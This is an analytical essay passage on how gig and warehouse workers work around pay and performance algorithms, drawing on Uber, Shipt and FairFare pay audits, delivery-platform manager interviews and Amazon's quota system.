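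| False belief | Workers gain nothing | It fades when they get accurate information that they trust | It follows friendships and online groups | They describe a rule that the records contradict |
| Opportunism | Workers gain, and customers or colleagues lose | It moves to the next loophole | It varies little with pay or conditions | They give shifting reasons or none |

A good rule change alters one thing at a time. Uber's surge pricing used to multiply a driver's pay, so a surge of 1.6 added $6 to a $10 trip and $24 to a $40 trip. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) shows that drivers could earn more by refusing short trips during a surge, because the surge might be over by the time they finished a short trip, while a long trip locked in the higher rate. Nazerzadeh worked at Uber, and the research informed a new system that adds a fixed amount, such as $7.80, to most trips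 whatever their length.

According to one analysis, the new pay formula reduces the incentive to refuse short trips even if drivers' total pay stays the same. Such a change can help show why drivers refuse these trips. If they refused fewer afterward, the old formula was at least partly responsible, since their total pay had not risen. If they refused just as many, the level of pay or the nuisance of short trips would be a better explanation.

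Evidence from several sites helps when the people and companies differ but the rule is the same. *Randomized FIFO Mechanisms* (Castro, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compares Amazon drivers who hung phones in trees with Uber and Lyft drivers who crowded around airport terminals. All three companies offered work to the nearest driver. They probably didn't all happen to attract unusually devious people, so the matching rule is the more likely cause. But this evidence can't easily distinguish a faulty metric from a conflict over pay, because low pay can be just as widespread as a bad rule.

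Later events at the airports complicate the test for opportunism. Many platforms replaced matching by distance with a virtual queue, which resolved the crowding. But a driver at the front of the queue could now refuse a trip and get another offer within seconds. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, a short trip paid $10 to $20 on average and a long one could pay $60. If each refusal took 10 seconds and twelve drivers refused in turn, a passenger would have waited two minutes without a driver and might well cancel.

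The new system had fixed the crowding but left the unequal fares in place, and a driver who has queued for two hours has an ordinary reason to refuse a $10 trip. The drivers' move from one workaround to another can still look like opportunism. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), a simulation of companies under regulation, finds that many firms similarly respond to a rule change by moving to the next boundary they can exploit. An employer who sees workers switch tactics should therefore look for a second fault before concluding that they will exploit anything.

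It is also hard to measure how willing people are to game a system. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, studied American health insurers, which receive more public money when they report more diagnoses. In one example, an insurer with healthy customers reports that 10 percent have a condition when 5 percent do, and an insurer with sicker customers reports about 14 percent when the true rate is 12. The second insurer reports more illness but exaggerates much less. Chang and colleagues prove that an observer who doesn't know the true rates can't determine how averse each insurer is to gaming. Under further assumptions, the observer can rank the insurers by that aversion by estimating what each would have reported about the other's customers.

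A warehouse could rank stowers in the same way, by comparing their scans of similar goods. But the method assumes that gaming explains the whole gap between the true and reported figures. The ranking can help a manager decide whom to check first, but it can't rule out a broken scanner or a bad shelf layout, so a manager who used it to punish people would be assuming that they had gamed the figures.

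False beliefs about how an algorithm works are probably common. In a user study reported in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024), people who were given information about how much each feature counted still tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important one, especially when the system had more features. People who have to infer a rule from their friends' results can do worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) describes a simulated borrower who would have received a loan if she had reported her details unchanged. Most of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, altered her details and was refused too.

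Comparing workers' beliefs about the algorithm with records of what it did can show whether those beliefs are false, as a later audit did with drivers' suspicions about Uber's pay. A false belief may show that the company has explained the system badly, but it does not show that the algorithm's objective is wrong.

Of the four kinds of evidence, only workers' own explanations directly give a reason. They are most useful when they are specific enough to check. For example, "the route sends me past the same shelf three times" can be checked against the route, but checking "the target is unfair" first requires agreement on what fair means. Workers may also leave out less flattering motives, or say nothing if admitting to a trick could get them fired, so an anonymous interview may get a better answer than a disciplinary meeting.

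A workaround often has more than one explanation. Drivers who stage a shortage to raise surge prices may be both angry about their pay and opportunistic. If a warehouse began giving extra credit for bulky goods, and pickers then chose the chocolate bars first only a third as often, the employer could fairly attribute most of that habit to the metric and look for another reason for the rest.

### What resistance leaves out

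Workers have little reason to resist faults that don't harm them. If a ride-hailing app overcharged passengers but paid drivers the usual amount, drivers might never notice, and wouldn't change their behaviour if they did. Workers also have a reason to keep quiet about faults that benefit them, such as a no-show fee that is easy to collect. The stuck university in *Gaming Helps!* similarly learns nothing about a feature that nobody has a reason to change. Resistance therefore reveals harm to workers better than harm to customers or the public.

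The other blind spot is workers who are harmed but lack the means to respond. Bechavod and colleagues assume that everyone has some capacity to change their features, and Alhanouti and Naghizadeh assume that everyone can take any of the available actions. A picker already working flat out may have no such capacity. This picker looks satisfied in the records, as does the courier who takes a $3 order for petrol money.

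The absence of workarounds can be fairly good evidence that a target is harmless if workers feel secure, but almost no evidence if they fear dismissal. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new target is harmful. In one warehouse, workers are secure enough that a harmful target would lead to visible workarounds 80 percent of the time. In another, they are so afraid of dismissal that it would do so only 10 percent of the time. Assume that a harmless target never leads to workarounds. If the manager sees none, the chance that the target is harmful falls to about 17 percent in the first warehouse, but only to about 47 percent in the second.

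The people least able to resist a system may also be the ones it harms most. Podimata describes work by Milli and others on the "social burden" of a scoring rule, measured by the effort people need to obtain a favourable decision. They found that when a decision-maker makes a rule harder to game, the extra effort can fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups. If something similar happens at work, a company that investigates only the sites with the most resistance may start with the workers most able to object and overlook the sites with the worst conditions.

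When workers comply with an algorithm instead of working around it, injury records, staff turnover and earnings after expenses can reveal some problems that their behavior doesn't. An employer could also lower the work target for a month at a few randomly chosen warehouses. If workers there started taking breaks they had previously skipped, they had probably complied because of pressure.

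## Drivers' suspicions tested against pay records

Many drivers suspect that Uber keeps too much of the fare. Testing this requires comparing fares with drivers' pay over many trips, but Uber's British app doesn't show drivers the fare for each trip. Some drivers have therefore pooled their records and had researchers analyse them.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such audit of Uber's pay, covering more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. The researchers worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit directed by the activist James Farrar. The drivers authorised the non-profit to make subject access requests for them, which are legal demands for a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about someone.

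### From complaints to questions

Uber used to set British fares by distance and time and keep a fixed share, at first 20 percent and later 25. It introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in February 2023 and had extended it nationwide by that summer. Uber now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the place, the time, the chance that someone will cancel and other factors it doesn't disclose. Its take rate, the share of the fare it keeps, therefore varies from trip to trip.

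Uber also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports. Some drivers started asking passengers what they had paid, which Uber has since banned. One driver earned £32 for a trip and learned that the passenger had paid £64.

A few months after the change, the researchers and an organiser held a session where they showed 15 drivers simple charts of pay data and asked what the audit should examine. The discussion affected how the researchers measured pay. Uber counts working time from the moment a driver accepts a job until the drop-off, whereas a British employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend waiting for a job. Drivers called the pay line that included waiting "the real line", so the audit reports pay both with and without waiting time.

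Some suspicions were harder to measure. One driver described rejecting two jobs, receiving no more, and wondering, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" The researchers responded by comparing drivers' acceptance rates with their pay, which is related but doesn't show whether Uber withholds jobs from people who refuse them.

### Rebuilding the take rate

Uber typically answered a request with 40 to 45 files, which had no common trip number to connect a fare with the driver's payment. The researchers rebuilt the take rate in four steps:

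1. They found the passenger's fare in one file and the driver's payments in another.
2. They matched payments to trips by their times.
3. They divided the driver's payment by the fare to get the driver's share, and counted the rest as Uber's.
4. They checked with drivers and customers that the recorded fares were the ones passengers had paid.

By this method, the £64 trip has a take rate of 50 percent.

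The method doesn't work for the year starting in February 2022. Uber changed its payment arrangements that month after losing a Supreme Court case, and the fare field in its files stopped showing what the passenger had paid. The field showed passenger fares again once dynamic pricing began. The audit's 25 percent baseline therefore comes from before February 2022, and nobody can work out Uber's cut in the last year of the old system from these files.

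### What the records showed

| Drivers' suspicion | Result |
|---|---|
| Uber takes more than 25 percent | The mean stayed at 25 percent, but the median rose to 29. Uber took over half of some fares and lost money on other trips |
| Pay is getting worse | Hourly pay, counting waiting time, fell from £22.20 to £19.06 after inflation and before drivers' costs |
| Drivers wait longer for jobs | Waiting rose by over an hour a week from 2022. In most months since 2023, drivers waited longer than they carried passengers |
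| Refusing jobs leads to worse treatment | Drivers whose pay held up had somewhat higher acceptance rates, for reasons the records don't show |
| Pay has become unpredictable | Models trained on 2022 trips failed to predict pay in 2023 |

Hourly pay fell by about 14 percent when waiting time is counted. On Uber's definition, which leaves out waiting, it fell only 3 percent, from £37.01 to £35.91. Dividing the first measure by the second suggests that drivers spent roughly 60 percent of their logged-in time on jobs before the change and 53 percent after. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from extra waiting rather than lower pay for the work itself.

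This fits another of the drivers' complaints, that Uber had recruited too many people; one spoke of "10,000 new drivers on the road". Uber doesn't pay for waiting time, so extra drivers cost it little and help passengers get a car quickly. Drivers who blame dynamic pricing for a drop in their weekly earnings may be seeing the effect of Uber's decision to recruit more drivers.

Averages can also change because different people are driving, so the researchers followed 114 drivers who had worked throughout the year before and the year after. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues say this drop is larger than the one across all drivers, which could be true only if these figures, unlike the others, are not adjusted for inflation. The drivers who earned more and those who earned less did not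 differ clearly in experience or hours worked.

The result on predictability is weaker than it looks. The researchers trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 details, such as distance and time of day. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022. One trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, but one trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024. Binns and colleagues conclude that dynamic pricing made drivers' hard-won knowledge less useful, although drivers could rebuild it over time.

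But a model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023 and 0.83 on trips from 2024. If pay patterns from 2017 still helped predict pay in those years, dynamic pricing can't have overturned them completely. The −54 may be partly due to changes in Uber's files during 2022.

### How a stable mean hid a larger cut

Uber had said its take rate was stable, and the mean supports this. But a mean of percentages gives a £10 trip as much weight as a £30 one. In the following invented example, Uber used to keep 25 percent of every fare.

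| Passenger's fare | Uber's cut before | Uber's cut after |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | £2.50 | £0.50 (5 percent) |
| £10 | £2.50 | £1.50 (15 percent) |
| £10 | £2.50 | £2.90 (29 percent) |
| £20 | £5.00 | £6.60 (33 percent) |
| £30 | £7.50 | £12.90 (43 percent) |
| **£80 in total** | **£20.00** | **£24.40** |

The five new percentages still have a mean of 25, and their median is 29. But Uber now keeps 30.5 percent of the money, because it takes the largest percentages from the most expensive trips.

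The audit found a similar pattern. Uber's cut tended to be higher on trips where passengers paid more per minute. The amount Uber kept after paying the driver rose 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour on a trip. This isn't profit, since Uber has other costs. Dynamic pricing may not explain all of the increase. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, and according to the paper, Uber took only 20 percent until 2021. The paper also doesn't mention adjusting these figures for inflation.

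Binns went further in the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025), saying that "the more the customer pays, the less the driver actually earns per minute". The evidence for this is less convincing because the researchers sorted trips by the size of Uber's cut rather than by the fare. Trips with a large cut would tend to combine high fares with low pay even if Uber set the two independently. The analysis does show that drivers can no longer count on a share of a higher fare.

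The Oxford press release also reported that Uber's commission had risen from around 25 to 29 percent, without explaining that 29 percent was a median or that the mean had not changed. Readers therefore could not tell that Uber and its drivers were both partly right.

### Uber's reply

Uber rejected the audit. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study that finds drivers see drop* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company did not recognise the figures. The spokesperson also said that British drivers had earned over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from a year earlier, and that a weekly summary showed drivers how much they and Uber had each received. In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber called some of the claims "totally false" and said that drivers see their potential earnings before they accept a trip.

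These replies mostly don't address the audit's findings. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or drivers work longer hours. Uber introduced the weekly figure only around the end of 2024, and drivers can't work out from a weekly average how much Uber kept from a particular trip.

Uber has a better argument about accounting. It subtracts passengers' discounts and third-party fees, such as London's congestion charge, when it calculates its take rate, but the audit does not. Suppose a trip has a full price of £20, the passenger has a £4 discount and the driver receives £14. The audit counts £6 as Uber's cut, or 30 percent, although Uber has only £2 left. Binns and colleagues argue that the full price is what Uber thinks the trip is worth. The full price is a fair basis for measuring how much reaches the driver, but using it exaggerates what Uber keeps.

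The sample is also weak, because the audit covered only 258 of Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers. All of them had signed up with an organisation that campaigns against the company's practices, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed during the study, and the researchers accept that they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay or waiting time. Their evidence is stronger on the varying take rate, which is part of how dynamic pricing works.

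### What Uber's algorithm is trying to do

The audit measures what happened to pay, but several objectives could have produced the same results. Uber may have tuned the system to keep more money from passengers willing to pay more. It may also be moving pay between trips so that drivers accept the less attractive ones. An Uber spokesman described something like this when the company changed its American pay system. According to The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), he said a "balancing" of payments would mean lower pay for longer trips and higher pay for shorter ones.

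If the British system does the same, the large cuts Uber takes on some trips help pay for trips on which it loses money. Airport drivers who now refuse short trips might welcome that. But offsetting losses this way wouldn't by itself leave Uber with more money per hour.

Uber may also tailor offers to individuals. Binns and colleagues quote its chief executive telling investors in 2024 that the focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. The audit did not test whether two drivers would receive different offers for the same trip. Researchers would need to compare offers made to similar drivers at the same moment to find out, and they would probably need Uber's internal targets to establish what Uber is aiming for.

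The results still matter by the drivers' own standard, regardless of what Uber intended. TaxiPoint reports that a union federation has used them to call for government action. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that an organisation linked to Worker Info Exchange began a collective claim over Uber's pay algorithm in September 2026, and that Uber categorically rejects the allegations.

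### Shipt's winners and losers

Shipt, a grocery-delivery company owned by Target, was easier to audit because its old pay formula was public. Workers earned $5 per order plus 7.5 percent of the order's value. In 2020 Shipt began switching them to a secret formula, which it said reflected the effort each order took, including driving and shopping time. Many workers suspected that the new formula paid them less.

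Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, describe the Shipt Calculator, which they developed with worker-organisers and the non-profit Coworker.org. Workers texted screenshots of their pay history to an automated number. Software extracted the figures and could reply with each worker's average pay and what they would have earned under the old formula. After removing doubtful readings and workers with fewer than ten orders, the researchers had 5,271 orders from 140 people.

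They then applied the old formula to each order that Shipt had paid under the new one. For example, a worker earned $14.00 for one order worth $187.55, but would have earned $19.07 under the old formula. This design is better than comparing average pay before and after the change because both figures are for the same order, so a quiet month or heavier traffic can't explain the difference.

Shipt's new formula paid $0.57 more per order on average, but 41 or 42 percent of workers (the paper gives both figures) earned less, and half of those lost at least 10 percent. The same people tended to lose week after week, so chance alone doesn't explain the losses. Shipt had said that pay "has remained stable overall", according to Vice's *Target's Delivery App Workers to Be Paid by a Blackbox Algorithm Nationwide*. As at Uber, the company's statement about the average did not contradict many workers'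 complaints.

It is less clear whether workers who earned less under the new formula had a fair complaint by Shipt's own standard. A formula that rewards effort should pay less than the old one for a quick but expensive order. The Calculator did not collect mileage or shopping time, so its data couldn't show whether the new formula rewarded effort.

The workers who spoke to Vice complained especially about large orders, some with hundreds of items. The researchers excluded orders above $500 and payments above $55 to remove misread screenshots, but this may also have removed some of the large orders that mattered most to those workers.

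### When drivers guessed too high

A third audit found that workers were wrong about an important figure. For *FairFare* (2025), Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues worked with a Colorado union that wanted evidence to support a fare transparency law. The researchers first suggested putting a code in each car so that passengers could report what they had paid. Union members objected that drivers could lose their accounts if a passenger complained.

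Drivers logged in through Argyle, a payroll-data service that could retrieve fares and driver pay from Uber. The researchers checked Argyle's figures by taking rides with a colleague who drove for Uber. They collected 76,625 trips by 45 drivers from 2017 to 2024. Uber's average cut on these trips was 30 percent.

Before showing drivers their own results, FairFare asked them to guess Uber's average cut. Their guesses averaged 55 percent, while the records showed 33 percent. That probably differs from the 30 percent figure because it averages drivers rather than trips. It may also be slightly high, because the researchers excluded trips on which Uber lost money, which the British audit included. Memories of higher cuts don't fully explain the drivers' guesses, because the weekly average peaked at about 44 percent, in 2021 and 2022.

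Drivers may have made this mistake because of how they learned about fares. Several described angry passengers who complained about the price and then compared figures with them. Passengers who felt they had paid a normal fare had less reason to mention it, so drivers heard mostly about the worst trips, including some with cuts of 80 percent or more.

The drivers were wrong about the size of Uber's cut, but correcting their belief would not resolve the conflict over pay. On average they thought 21 percent would be fair, and Uber was taking well over that.

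FairFare also shows that averages can be misleading. Uber's mean cut was 31 percent on trips with surge pricing, barely higher than on all trips. But the most common cut was about 39 percent on surge trips and 27 percent on other trips.

The union's organisers did not entirely welcome the lower figure. According to Calacci and colleagues, the organisers looked for ways to produce data that agreed with members' stories, and often found extreme cases more useful than averages. That is understandable in a campaign, but publicising only the 80 percent trips is as selective as a company publicising only its mean. The organisers credited FairFare with helping them argue for a Colorado transparency law, though the researchers could not trace any of its specific wording to their data. One of the researchers worked part-time for the union, and the team acknowledges its sympathy with workers.

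### What pooling takes

"They want to hide how much commission they are taking from you," one British driver said. That suspicion is almost impossible to test as stated, but records can support or refute a more specific claim, that Uber takes more than 25 percent of the typical fare. One driver's records would rarely be enough, because that driver's trips might be unusual. Similarly, a Shipt worker whose pay fell could not have known from their own screenshots that most others were earning the same or more.

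Pooling records takes a lot of work. Before the Calculator, Shipt's organisers spent hours typing out orders from screenshots. *FareShare* (2025) describes American organisers facing the same error-prone task when they contest drivers' deactivations. Subject access requests provide more reliable data, but Binns and colleagues warn that platforms often respond only after complaints to regulators and help from lawyers.

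Workers also need someone who can analyse the data. When Calacci and Pentland published their results, no workers' group had yet used the Calculator without researchers. The researchers therefore have considerable influence, because seemingly minor choices, such as dropping trips on which Uber lost money, can change the result.

There is some demand for tools that workers could use more routinely. For *Supporting Gig Worker Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing* (2024), Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues spoke to 11 American policy experts and 14 gig workers, and both groups wanted better data on pay and unpaid time. Sixteen workers from three platforms later tried a data-sharing system for a week in *Gig2Gether* (2025), and some imagined using it to investigate their theories about the algorithms together.

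Privacy concerns may limit how many drivers join a pooled audit. Trip records show where and when somebody worked, and may reveal most of their income. Worker Info Exchange processed the raw Uber files on a dedicated laptop in its office, and the Oxford researchers received data without names. FairFare stores drivers' names separately from their trips, but a court order could still expose who took part. Organisers said some drivers remained wary even after repeated requests. A pooled audit, like resistance itself, may therefore miss some of the people the algorithm treats worst.

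## How employers suppress, patch or absorb workarounds

Drivers who pool their records find out what the software did only months or years later. Their employer has the same data immediately, along with much that workers never see, so it is usually the first able to notice when workers get around its system. How the employer responds determines whether it learns anything from them.

An employer can punish the workers, close the loophole, tolerate the conduct, or correct the fault that made it worthwhile. Suppose that couriers keep declining cheap orders because each refusal raises the fee. Their platform could respond in any of these ways:

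| Response | What the platform does | What happens to the information |
|---|---|---|
| Punish | Blocks couriers who refuse too often | Refusals fall, whether or not the orders pay enough |
| Close the loophole | Caps the fee | The platform has learned how couriers raised the fee, but not why |
| Tolerate or absorb | Passes the order to somebody else | The refusals stay in the data, and nobody asks about them |
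| Correct | Works out which orders cost couriers more than they pay, and raises the base fee | The platform uses it |

Only a correction uses the refusals as evidence about pay. Another response may still be right, because the couriers may be refusing orders that pay well. But the platform can't know that until someone checks, and the other three responses don't require a check. Uber made a correction when it replaced its old surge pay formula, which research had shown made short trips a bad deal for drivers.

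### What platform managers see

*Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) draws on 37 interviews with the people who make these choices. The interviewees were 17 current and former managers who between them had worked for ten food and grocery delivery platforms.

Managers rarely watch a courier work, so to detect workarounds they depend on oddities in the data, such as one person completing an implausible number of orders. Often they can't tell how the courier did it. One manager said that an issue was really difficult to spot within a week or two, and others attributed their discoveries to luck.

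They then try to explain the oddity. Some first check whether their own system is badly set up, and this is when they are most likely to find a fault. They then classify the conduct as gaming, fraud or industrial action, which largely determines what happens next. Managers mostly responded to gaming and fraud with countermeasures, but a strike, which one manager said "the algorithm can't fix", made them ask what the couriers wanted.

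Strikes are public, and managers worried more about investors and the company's reputation than about the money lost. One manager estimated that a strike before Valentine's Day had cost about "13k" and called that "peanuts". Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that open protest may therefore win more for couriers than covert tactics do. That fits what the managers said, although the study did not compare what couriers gained.

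Platforms also tolerated conduct they knew was dishonest. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 the company was aware of a lot of fraud, but "nobody cared about it because we were growing business". Another described constant friction between the fraud team and the country heads, whose targets rewarded growth. A courier at such a company could have used the same trick for years and then lost their account for it only because the company's priorities had changed.

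When platforms did act, they often closed the loophole for everyone. One platform capped fees at £45 to stop couriers from pushing them up by refusing orders. If couriers keep rejecting an order for more than 15 minutes, the platform tells the customer that no riders are available, though there may be several nearby who are unwilling to take it. It also introduced a two-digit code that customers give on delivery, because some couriers were marking meals as delivered and keeping them. False deliveries fell to a tenth of their previous level, but the code also takes honest couriers a little extra time at each delivery.

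Dasgupta and colleagues argue that workers who exploit such gaps "effectively test and debug" the systems that control them, without pay. This describes location faking well, since it led to closer tracking even of couriers who had never faked anything. The description is rather generous when applied to couriers who keep a customer's food.

Ten of the 17 managers in the study worked for the same platform or had recently left it. The researchers had no internal documents to check the managers' accounts against, and they didn't interview couriers. The managers may also have made their decisions sound more orderly than they were.

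### Punishment and secrecy

One manager described a "laddering" of penalties, in which the platform notifies the courier, then warns them, then blocks the account temporarily, and finally permanently. To make fraud unprofitable, another platform blocked workers for a couple of hours as soon as its software flagged something suspicious, and tied the rule to their bonuses. The manager reported a remarkable fall in gaming and fraud. The fall doesn't show that the flags were right, because honest workers would also avoid anything that might get them blocked.

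Employers have a strong case for punishing some conduct. In one scheme, a courier posed as a customer, placed an order, collected the food and then cancelled. Because the restaurant had already prepared the meal, the platform had to pay for it, and the restaurant gave the courier a share of the payment. Better dispatch software would not make this acceptable. Faked locations take jobs from couriers who report theirs honestly. Some platforms use facial recognition to detect rented or borrowed accounts. Customers have an interest in this too, because otherwise the platform may never have vetted the person at their door.

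The argument for secrecy is that people who know a rule can get round it. Warehouse workers who knew the longest gap between scans that the software would ignore could ask a colleague to scan an item just before the limit. But Cheon and Erickson found that secrecy did not stop Amazon's workers from learning how the tracking worked. Many searched online forums, and one eventually asked her manager. A company can reasonably hide the signals it uses to detect fraud, but it has a weaker case for hiding how it calculates pay or a target, since workers need to know this to spot an error.

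Uber removed passenger fares from British drivers' earnings reports and banned drivers from asking passengers what they paid. Both measures are hard to defend as fraud prevention, because knowing the fare for a completed trip gives a driver little to exploit. Passengers may well dislike being asked, which is a fair reason for the ban but not for removing the figures. When Lyft gave drivers clearer information about their share of fares, they became only slightly more selective.

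Secrecy can also make workers more suspicious than the facts warrant, as it probably did with the American drivers who greatly overestimated Uber's cut. Uber could have corrected that impression by showing them the fares.

### Correcting records one by one

Warehouse managers often absorb a fault by correcting the records it affects. When Amazon's software records time off task, the worker has to account for the gap, which one of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees called "bridging dead time". A manager who accepts the explanation can clear the record. Managers can also correct entries and create new ones for work that the scanners don't capture. One worker's record showed an hour's break when she had been working. She said her managers believed her explanation because she had a decent relationship with them.

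Here human review works roughly as it should, at least for her. But it can also hide the fault from everyone else. Suppose a conveyor belt stops for ten minutes and the software records 40 packers as idle. A conscientious manager clears all 40 entries, so nobody is punished unfairly. But these manual corrections also make the metric look accurate, and they erase 400 minutes of lost work from the warehouse's records, along with the best evidence for repairing the belt.

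Managers don't correct every error in the records. One worker said his managers sometimes accepted his explanation for a gap that wasn't his fault and sometimes gave him a verbal warning. If managers are more likely to believe workers they like, the remaining errors will collect in the records of workers they don't like. An analyst at head office could then blame those workers for errors caused by a faulty scanner.

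Managers also have their own scores to protect. Amazon measures throughput per hour, the total volume of goods divided by total hours worked. According to one interviewee, managers often "hide hours" in the system to improve this figure. If a team handles 9,000 items in 50 hours, its throughput is 180 an hour. If its manager hides five of those hours, the figure rises to 200 without anyone working faster. Senior managers might then conclude that 200 is a realistic target.

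A company could avoid much of this by keeping the original reading next to the corrected one, with a reason for each change. Forty corrections marked "belt stopped" would protect the packers and help the maintenance team locate the problem. This would work only if managers could record embarrassing reasons without damaging their own scores.

### Small victories

Workers can also absorb a fault themselves by finding a way to live with it. In *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, Cameron and Rahman studied a ride-hailing company and an online freelance market, given the pseudonyms RideHail and FindWork. Between them, the researchers worked and bought services on both platforms, conducted more than 180 interviews, and read messages from 200 freelance projects. Workers on both platforms depended on customer ratings that they considered arbitrary.

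Workers had the most room to resist before a job began. Drivers phoned passengers, supposedly to confirm a name or location, and listened for signs of a bad temper. They persuaded unwanted passengers to cancel so that it wouldn't count against the driver. At airports, this also kept the driver's place at the front of the queue. Some freelancers asked clients to promise five stars before they would start.

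During a job, the customer could watch and judge the work, so workers needed the customer to cooperate or not notice. Freelancers split one project into several contracts to collect several ratings. One freelancer failed to finish an app, refunded part of the fee, and withheld the partial source code until the unhappy client gave him a perfect score. Drivers who expected a bad rating sometimes cancelled the trip just before the destination, giving up part of the fare and the platform's insurance for the rest of the ride. After the job, workers could do little except rate the customer badly in return or file a dispute, which they rarely expected to win.

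Each success let someone keep working under a rating system they thought was unfair, but it also made the system look better than it was. The unfinished app's perfect score, for example, would have suggested that the client was fully satisfied. The resistance also hurt the platforms, which had to find new drivers for rejected passengers and lost commission on cancelled jobs. Cameron and Rahman conclude that covert resistance can both support and weaken a platform's control.

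It is unclear why the platforms tolerated these tactics. Many of these conversations took place in the platforms' own apps, where the companies could have monitored them. FindWork later added an automatic reminder not to move conversations off the platform, but took no action against people who did. Cameron and Rahman suggest that platforms must be careful not to supervise contractors too closely, because doing so could make them look like employers. But the researchers had no inside information, so they don't know whether either company was aware of the tactics.

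Cameron's *“Making Out” While Driving*, a four-year study of ride-hailing drivers, found two games that kept them engaged in the work. In the relational game, drivers sought high ratings by offering passengers conversation and small extras, and followed their score in the app. In the efficiency game, they tried to earn as much as possible for their time, did little extra for passengers, and kept their own records because the app tracked these earnings poorly. Drivers worked hard at both games, but those playing for efficiency tended to treat the platform as an adversary, while the others were on friendlier terms with it.

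These games resemble "making out" in Burawoy's machine shop, and may have a similar effect. A driver who has just avoided a rude passenger and protected a high rating may feel less need to ask why one passenger's mood should matter so much. This is plausible but unproven, because neither study measured whether successful drivers complained less. Drivers who play for efficiency may even become better critics of the platform, because they keep their own accounts.

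### Why workers keep good methods to themselves

Some workarounds are worth copying. If batch scanning saves time, warehouse managers should want every stower to use it, but the ratchet effect gives stowers a reason not to mention it.

In a hypothetical example, a worker earns £2,000 a month for meeting a target of 100 items an hour, plus £20 for every percent above it. She finds a method that lets her handle 110 an hour with no more effort. If she reveals the method, she earns £2,200 in the first month. Her employer then raises the target by 10 percent, so she has to handle 110 an hour to earn £2,000.

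If she keeps the method secret, she can meet the old target with about 44 minutes to spare in an eight-hour shift. If this rest is worth £100 a month to her and she expects to stay for a year, secrecy is worth £1,200 and disclosure only £200.

To change her mind, the employer could promise not to raise the target for a while. Let *G* be her extra monthly pay while the old target lasts, *R* the monthly value of the rest she gives up, *T* the number of months she expects to stay, and *m* the number of months for which the target stays put. Disclosure pays if

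*mG* > *TR*

With these numbers, the target has to stay put for more than six months. She also has to believe the promise. If she thinks the employer will keep it with probability *p*, and will otherwise raise the target after one month as before, disclosure pays if

*G*(*pm* + 1 − *p*) > *TR*

A nine-month promise is enough only if she thinks the employer is at least 63 percent likely to keep it. For a one-year promise, the threshold is 46 percent.

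The employer could instead pay her up front for the method. Any payment over £1,000 would make disclosure worthwhile even if the target went up after a month, so she wouldn't have to trust anyone about the target. The employer could probably afford this, because it was willing to pay £200 a month for the extra output and, after raising the target, would get 11 months of that output without paying the bonus.

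Her colleagues need a promise too, because a higher target also applies to people who can't use the method. This helps explain why machinists in Burawoy's shop shunned "rate busters". If the method breaks a rule, she also needs protection from punishment for using it. A manager's word may not be enough, since the manager may change jobs or come under pressure to raise output. A written agreement with a fixed end date, which a union or an arbitrator could enforce, would be easier to believe.

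### The ratchet at Amazon

*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report on Amazon's warehouses by the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), states that workers gain nothing by meeting their quotas but face discipline if they miss them. In the terms of the example, *G* is zero, so a worker would have no reason to reveal a better method even if Amazon promised never to raise the target.

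In its reply to the committee, Amazon said that it bases its expectations on what the team at each site actually accomplishes in a given week, adjusted for things like the season, and argued that this keeps them achievable for the vast majority. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that managers invent impossible targets, but the expectation can still rise if a faster method spreads through the team. A single picker in a large warehouse hardly affects the average, so she can use the method with little risk as long as she doesn't teach it to everyone else.

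Amazon's disciplinary system may give her another reason to stay silent. The committee reports that in jobs such as picking and packing, the software ranks workers and sends automatic write-ups to the slowest 5 percent, so a worker who helps slower colleagues speed up moves closer to the bottom herself. In October 2020 Amazon exempted anyone who reached at least half the expected rate, which would have protected most workers, but the committee could not establish whether that exemption still applied.

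### When the employer already knows

The Senate inquiry suggests that Amazon had already studied one of the most serious complaints about its warehouses, that the pace of work injures people. In the earlier examples, the employer lacked information that workers had. Senator Bernie Sanders, who chaired the committee, opened the inquiry in June 2023. His staff interviewed 135 workers and obtained 285 documents from Amazon, but the company did not hand over the internal messages they requested.

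Injury rates at Amazon fell unexpectedly in the spring of 2020, to 40 percent below their 2019 level. An internal team began a study called Project Soteria to find out why. The team examined the work of about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 possible factors. Early in the pandemic, Amazon had stopped disciplining people for working slowly and had given them unlimited unpaid time off. The team concluded that both policies had reduced injuries. In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for speed. Every 15 extra hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15 percent lower likelihood of reporting an injury.

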